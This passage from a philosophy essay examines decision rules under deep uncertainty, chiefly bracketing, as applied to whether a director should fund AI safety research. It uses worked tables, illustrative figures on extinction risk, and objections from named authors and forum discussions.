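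Risk aversion can also count against control research without recommending extinction. On the hopeful valuation, acting still scores higher than doing nothing with R(x) = x^1.5 (0.713 against 0.710), but it scores lower with R(x) = x³ (0.265 against 0.269). The research moves probability from Rogue, which is worth 0.7, to a much better future and two worse ones, and a very cautious person dislikes that spread. But to be that cautious, she would have to value an even chance of 100 new species only as much as 12 or 13 certain ones. The same attitude would favour research that made Malevolent less likely.

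### When the choice of rule matters

If the grant had a higher expected value than keeping the money on every probability function, the choice between most decision rules would not matter. Maximality, maximin, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and any weighted average would all favour the grant. Robust satisficing might rank the two options equally, and a sufficiently risk-averse rule might still reject the grant.

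When the grant does good on some credence functions in the set and harm on others, the choice of decision rule can determine whether to make it, as it does with the three valuations. But the grant isn't robustly positive just because a rule favors it. A director who follows maximin because of the bleak valuation still has a credence function on which the work does harm.

Removing the sceptical valuation would make more difference than changing the decision rule. Acting is better on the other two valuations, so maximality, maximin and minimax regret would then all require it. The sceptical valuation differs from the hopeful one only in making Benevolent worth less than Rogue. So in this example, the director has less reason to worry about which rule is correct than about whether relatively benevolent humans might do worse with the future than AI systems that had taken power from them.

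## Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Most people choosing between buying bednets and granting a sick child's wish would buy the bednets, without first working out the effects on the next million years. In a September 2025 paper, Kollin and colleagues turn this habit into a decision rule called bracketing. An altruist bases her decision on the effects she can compare and sets aside those she is clueless about. If the director's grant clearly helps people alive now, and its effects on the far future are indeterminate, bracketing may imply that she should make it.

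In a forum post explaining bracketing, Clifton stresses that it is a rival view of what altruists ought to do, not a shortcut for estimating total expected value. A grant can therefore be the right choice under bracketing without being robustly positive.

### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

To use bracketing, we list the places where value can occur, which Kollin and colleagues call beneficiaries. These may be people or regions of space and time. For any group of beneficiaries, we can ask whether one option has a higher expected value for that group on every probability function in the credal set.

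In bottom-up bracketing, the director considers beneficiaries one at a time. She leaves out each one for whom the comparison is indeterminate, adds up the effects on the rest, and chooses the option with the better total. In the bednet example, she leaves out future generations. The remaining comparison is 10 units for one child against 1 unit for the other, so she buys the bednets.

Kollin and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. It involves three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cleo, and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

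| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ben does better under A if the event happens and under B if it doesn't, and for Cleo it is the other way round. The comparison is indeterminate for each of them, so the bottom-up rule leaves them both out. Only Ann remains, and she is 1 unit better off under A. The rule therefore recommends A, even though B is 9 units better in total whether or not the event happens.

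Kollin and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the rule is revised to check the total first and bracket only when the total is indeterminate. Suppose the director is so clueless about the effects on a fourth beneficiary that the total becomes indeterminate. The revised rule then leaves out everyone but Ann and recommends A, though B is still certain to be better for Ben and Cleo taken together.

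Top-down bracketing avoids this by starting with groups. A bracket-set is a group of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is determinate once the effects on them are added together. It is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. An option wins if it is at least as good as the alternative for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one. If it is better for some maximal bracket-sets and worse for others, or if there are no maximal bracket-sets, the rule gives no verdict. In the example, Ann, Ben and Cleo form the only maximal bracket-set, so B wins. In the bednet case, the only maximal bracket-set is the two children.

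Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule because it agrees with the total whenever the total is determinate. It always favours a robustly positive project over the baseline, whereas the bottom-up rule may not.

The top-down rule is also odd, because it can recommend A for each half of a group but B for the whole group. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gains 1 unit under A, just as Ann does. If one analyst applies the rule to only Ann and Ben, and another applies it to only Cleo and Dan, both will recommend A. But the rule recommends B for all four people, because the total is then 20 against 12. So the director can't safely divide the assessment of a project among her staff and count their verdicts.

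Impartial Partially's prize-winning essay in the 2026 competition defends the bottom-up rule on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individuals. If Ann has a complaint against B and nobody else has a complaint against either option, the essay argues, we shouldn't override her for the sake of a total that no individual receives. In the judges' comments, published by Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni says the essay moved him towards the rule. But it is certain that either Ben or Cleo would receive 20 units under B, and it would be hard to explain to that person why Ann's 1 unit came first.

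### The case from people alive now

To take illustrative figures, suppose a grant lowers the chance that AI kills everyone alive by between one and four in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 8 to 32 lives in expectation. Suppose also that its effects on the far future are equivalent to anything from a loss of 1 million lives to a gain of 3 million. The sign of the total is indeterminate, so maximality permits the director to make the grant or decline it. Under top-down bracketing, the director should make it. People alive now form a bracket-set, and adding the far future makes the comparison indeterminate, so effects outside that bracket-set don't count.

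The verdict depends on the ranges. In the table, the far-future range is the same in every example, and harm to animals is converted into an equivalent number of human lives. A dash means the example leaves animals out.

| People alive now | Animals in the near term | Both together | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 to +32 | – | – | Make the grant |
| −3 to +32 | – | – | None |
| +8 to +32 | −50 to −5 | −42 to +27 | None |
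| +8 to +32 | −7 to −5 | +1 to +27 | Make the grant |

The second row allows for side effects on people alive now. For instance, the project might delay AI that would have led to new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-minute delay would lead to about 11 deaths, more than the 8 lives the project saves in its least favourable case.

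A project that speeds up AI would bring the medicines sooner, but it might also make AI more dangerous. If each year of earlier arrival adds 2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone, each minute adds about 300 expected deaths. A speed-up of two seconds would then cancel the smallest benefit. So short a speed-up is enough because that benefit is tiny. If a project lowered the risk by a million times as much, the speed-up would have to be about 18 days.

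The director can't escape this problem by setting aside the speed-up on the grounds that she is clueless about its size. Bracketing leaves out beneficiaries rather than particular effects on them. A safety project might prevent a catastrophe or cause one, and either would affect the same people, so she has to count both possible effects or leave those people out altogether.

In the third row, the grant helps people and definitely harms animals, perhaps because people who survive go on farming them. The comparison is determinate for people and for animals separately, but not for both together. Each group is therefore a maximal bracket-set, and because only one of them favours the grant, the rule gives no verdict. In the last row, the harm to animals is always smaller than the benefit to people. People and animals together then form a single maximal bracket-set, which favours the grant. For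 the same reason, small losses to a few people don't prevent the rule from favouring the grant.

Uncomfortably, the rule can also go from giving no guidance to giving a clear recommendation just because someone becomes less certain. Suppose that, in the third row, the director becomes less sure about the animals, and her range for them widens to between −50 and +5. They no longer form a bracket-set, so only the people count and she should make the grant, even though she has learned nothing in its favour.

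The case for preventing extinction is stronger than the case for preventing a permanent loss of human control, because people who survived an AI takeover might live badly or quite well. Work that prevented only takeovers that people would survive could therefore have an indeterminate effect even on people alive now.

### Whether AI risk counts as near-term

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours causes that help people in the near future. We usually know more about our effects on people alive now than on those who will live in a million years, so bracketing is more likely to set aside the distant effects. They think Greaves and MacAskill are too confident that no reasonable credal set makes AI safety work look ineffective.

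When Clifton presented the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that it counts against AI safety. Many people who worry about the long-run future also think there is a fairly high chance that AI will soon kill the people who receive bednets. Leaving out the far future wouldn't remove that danger from the comparison.

Another participant replied that some concrete project would also have to lower the risk in expectation and do more good than the best alternatives for the beneficiaries who remain. The participant doubted that any project would lower the risk in expectation, because whether a project prevents or causes a catastrophe depends on unfamiliar processes about which there is little evidence. They also expected the best animal welfare projects to do more good for those beneficiaries, but were less confident of that.

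The comparison with animal welfare doesn't affect the director's question, which is only whether the grant is better than keeping the money. Bracketing removes one of her two main difficulties by making outcome robustness easy to establish for work against extinction. She no longer needs to know whether humans would run the distant future better than AI systems would, because it is enough that being killed is bad for people alive now. Implementation robustness is as hard to establish as before, because the harms in dispute, such as complacency, faster AI development and war, could all affect people alive now, and bracketing provides no new evidence about how likely they are.

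Bracketing doesn't always favor bednets either. Clifton warns that people who bracket must still consider indirect effects, since those whose lives the nets save may eat more meat. A donor who is sure that this harms animals, but not how much, is in the same position as the director in the third row.

### Dividing up the beneficiaries

We have so far treated the far future as a single beneficiary, which is convenient but hard to justify. If we divide it into several beneficiaries, the verdict can change.

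Suppose the beneficiaries are individual people. Almost any large project affects who is born. Imagine that one billion happy people will exist only if the director makes the grant, and a different billion only if she doesn't. If never existing counts as zero, the grant is clearly good for one group and bad for the other, but which effect is larger depends on the probability function. Each group belongs to a maximal bracket-set, and the grant is better relative to one set and worse relative to the other. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to make the grant, however clearly the grant helps people alive now. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett publish, DiGiovanni makes a similar point about bednets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

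We get a different answer if the beneficiaries are regions of space and time, such as a particular square mile of land in the year 3000. Different people may live there happily depending on whether the director makes the grant. She has no idea which option makes that region better, so she sets it aside. If the same is true of every distant region, the choice depends only on the effects on people alive now.

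Clifton thinks bracketing by region is much more likely to give useful guidance than bracketing by person, but he admits that a region of space and time doesn't seem to matter morally, whereas a person arguably does. He finds some comfort in infinite ethics, which studies how to compare worlds containing infinitely many people, because theories there can also compare far more worlds if they are built on regions. That shows the problem isn't unique to bracketing, but it doesn't give the director a moral reason to divide the world by location.

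A defender of person-based bracketing might say that existing is neither better nor worse for someone than never existing, so we can ignore effects on people who would exist under only one option. But if the grant would bring someone into existence only to suffer terribly, that is surely a reason against it. Impartial Partially accepted this in the forum discussion, and thought a theory should give no verdict when the reasons really are unclear.

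There are other ways to count people. Mogensen, in comments that Aldred and Tremlett publish, suggests giving a name such as "Twiggy" to whoever will end up with 20 units if the director chooses B. Twiggy is Ben or Cleo, depending on the event. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, though not certain to be worse for either Ben or Cleo. DiGiovanni thinks the most plausible things to count are single moments of a person's life, rather than whole lives or regions. He and Clifton doubt that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will give much practical guidance.

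### Preferences that go in a circle

Both kinds of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give this example, in which the probability of the event could again be anything from 0 to 1:

| Option | Ann | Ben, if the event happens | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the director compares A with B, the effect on Ben is indeterminate, so only the effect on Ann counts and A wins. The same happens with B and C, and B wins. But C is better than A for Ben whatever happens, so the effect on him counts. His gain is always larger than Ann's loss, so C wins. The rule produces a cycle because it leaves Ben out of some comparisons but not others.

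Kollin and colleagues suggest a choice rule that permits all three options when they are available at once. What bracketing implies about AI safety can therefore depend on which other projects are available. A circle can't arise if the director has only the grant and the baseline to choose from. But if the grant beats the baseline, the baseline beats a third project, and the third project beats the grant, the director may choose any of them, including the baseline.

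The circle could also lead her to trade what she has for something worse. Suppose she holds A, and someone offers to swap it for a slightly worse version, A-minus. If she refuses, she can then swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, she can swap A for C. She reasons backwards. At the last step she would take C, so at the step before she would be choosing between B and C and would take B. Her choice now is therefore between A-minus and B. Bracketing favours A-minus, so she accepts it, even though she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

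Kollin and colleagues reply that she should compare total expected value before she brackets. She first rules out any plan that leads to an option determinately worse in total than one she could get by another plan she would be willing to carry out. C is 6 to 8 units better than A in total, so this excludes both keeping A and accepting A-minus. She then uses bracketing to choose between B and C, and ends up with B. This means she chooses B over A-minus, although bracketing ranks A-minus higher when those are the only two options. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think comparisons of total value should take priority.

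The reply stops her from making a pointless loss, but they admit that their rule may fail to recommend gathering information that would change which beneficiaries count. That is a serious gap for AI safety, because the most useful thing the director could fund may be a study showing whether a project lowers the risk on every probability function. A rule for deciding over time ought to be able to recommend such a study.

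### The effects that bracketing leaves out

Another objection is that bracketing ignores the problem of cluelessness instead of solving it, since the far future still matters even if we find it hard to assess.

Defenders of bracketing answer that it treats everyone by the same standard. It doesn't discount people for living far away or a long time from now, and it would leave out the director's neighbours if she were equally clueless about them. A participant in the forum discussion still found the reasons bracketing gives weaker than ordinary ones. On this view, we have an overwhelming reason to support a project that helps people nearby and is exactly neutral for everyone else, but only a "somewhat compelling" one if we are clueless about everyone else.

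The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom Kollin and colleagues quote, gives a stronger argument. He says that when the effects on someone are indeterminate, the reasons on each side don't cancel exactly, as they would in a tie, so a benefit to somebody else needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because they propose that indeterminate effects provide no reason either way.

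Suppose the 1 unit that repairing the hospital software adds to the grant goes to patients whom the grant doesn't otherwise affect. Under bracketing, the director should now make the grant, although its total is still negative on the pessimistic function. The same would be true if the other effects ranged from −4 million to +6 million. If the grant's only determinate effect were instead to waste one researcher's afternoon, bracketing would imply that she should not make it.

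The rule applies in the same way whether the remaining reason is a lost afternoon or saving 8 to 32 lives. It is hard to believe that a lost afternoon should decide whether to fund work that might save or end civilization. Saving 8 to 32 lives is a far weightier reason, and many people would feel bound by it whatever they thought about the far future.

### A version based on claims

A critic could also ask why what counts should depend on what we know. In *Cross-category irrelevance*, IsaacD instead decides what counts on moral grounds. He distinguishes the claims beings have about how well their lives go from impersonal value, such as the good of creating extra happy beings. He thinks no amount of impersonal value can weigh against a claim.

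This rests on the widely held intuition that we have a strong reason not to create a child who would have a miserable life, but no comparable duty to create one who would have a happy life. The view still applies to the long run, because people in the distant future will have claims as strong as ours. It forbids anyone to impose foreseeable, catastrophic harm on whoever lives then, even if we don't know who they will be.

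IsaacD's clearest example is climate policy. He would choose strong cuts in emissions over a policy that let the climate deteriorate and used the money saved to create vast numbers of happy minds. Scientists understand how warming harms people, and he doesn't weigh the happy minds against that harm.

This view removes the largest number, 10²⁴ future lives, from the usual argument for AI safety, because their loss would wrong nobody. IsaacD accepts that if everyone freely chose to have no more children, the resulting extinction would wrong nobody either. But an AI that killed everyone would violate the claims of 8 billion people. He therefore thinks the duty can support AI safety work, but only if there is good evidence that the work lowers the risk rather than raising it, which the director has struggled to find throughout.

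The view may also make it harder to support preventing extinction, because it counts miserable future lives but not happy ones. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a future in which 100 trillion beings suffer terribly. In expectation, a grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves 8 lives and adds 100 lives of terrible suffering. IsaacD could reply that a remote chance of suffering creates only a weak claim, and that the duty doesn't cover harms whose causes we don't understand. But the grant raises each living person's chance of survival by only one in a billion, so their claims to it are weak too.

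His duty also applies more naturally to AI companies than to the director. It forbids a company from carrying out plans that would foreseeably kill people. The director isn't imposing the harm, and a rule against causing catastrophes doesn't by itself require her to pay for preventing them.

### Setting aside whole moral views

Bracketing can also be applied to views about ethics and evidence when a person is unsure which to accept. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni 2025) begins with the worry that if the long-run effects of every act are indeterminate, an impartial altruist can't even object to kicking a puppy. Most people also put some weight on other views, such as that they should follow their conscience. But if they average an act's value across all their views, the range of values from the impartial view can be so wide that the average is indeterminate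 too.

His solution is to look for the largest set of views that gives a determinate verdict when combined. The clueless view doesn't imply that one should kick the puppy, so it is compatible with the other views' verdict that one shouldn't.

Suppose the director puts 60 per cent weight on maximising total value with imprecise credences, 10 per cent on acting on her best guess, and 30 per cent on top-down bracketing. The first column of figures applies if the grant is good for people alive now, and the second applies if it is bad for them.

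| View | Weight | Gain if the grant helps people alive now | Gain if it harms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value, imprecise credences | 60% | −4 to +6 | −4 to +6 |
| Best guess about total value | 10% | +1 | +1 |
| Top-down bracketing | 30% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weighted average of all three | | −2.15 to +3.85 | −2.45 to +3.55 |
| Average without the imprecise view | | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The last row uses the original weights without rescaling them. The average of all three views is indeterminate in both cases. Without the imprecise view, the director should make the grant if it helps people alive now and keep the money if it harms them.

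That result depends on how she compares the scores of different views. If acting on a best guess gave a score of +1,000 because it counted everyone in the far future, that score would decide the result in both columns despite its low weight. DiGiovanni resists favouring the long-run future in this way, though he doesn't think it obviously unreasonable, because the enormous figure depends on precise beliefs that he considers arbitrary and he finds the reasons for bracketing stronger. He tentatively concludes that his method favours near-term causes, but someone who shares Lewis's confidence in best guesses could use the same method and fund AI safety.

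The problem of how to divide things up also arises here. In an example by Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and must decide whether to tell the press or report it internally. Either choice is permissible if she counts her views as consequentialism and virtue ethics, but only one is permissible if she splits each of these into two more specific views and keeps the total weights the same.

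DiGiovanni suggests that the right answer may vary with the decision. Someone choosing a career gives up a great deal of near-term good by working on the long-run future, so he thinks the method at least permits a career focused on the near term. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, thinking about the question sacrifices little near-term good, and a great deal may depend on the answer. In that case, he thinks one should give the advice that one's longtermist views recommend.
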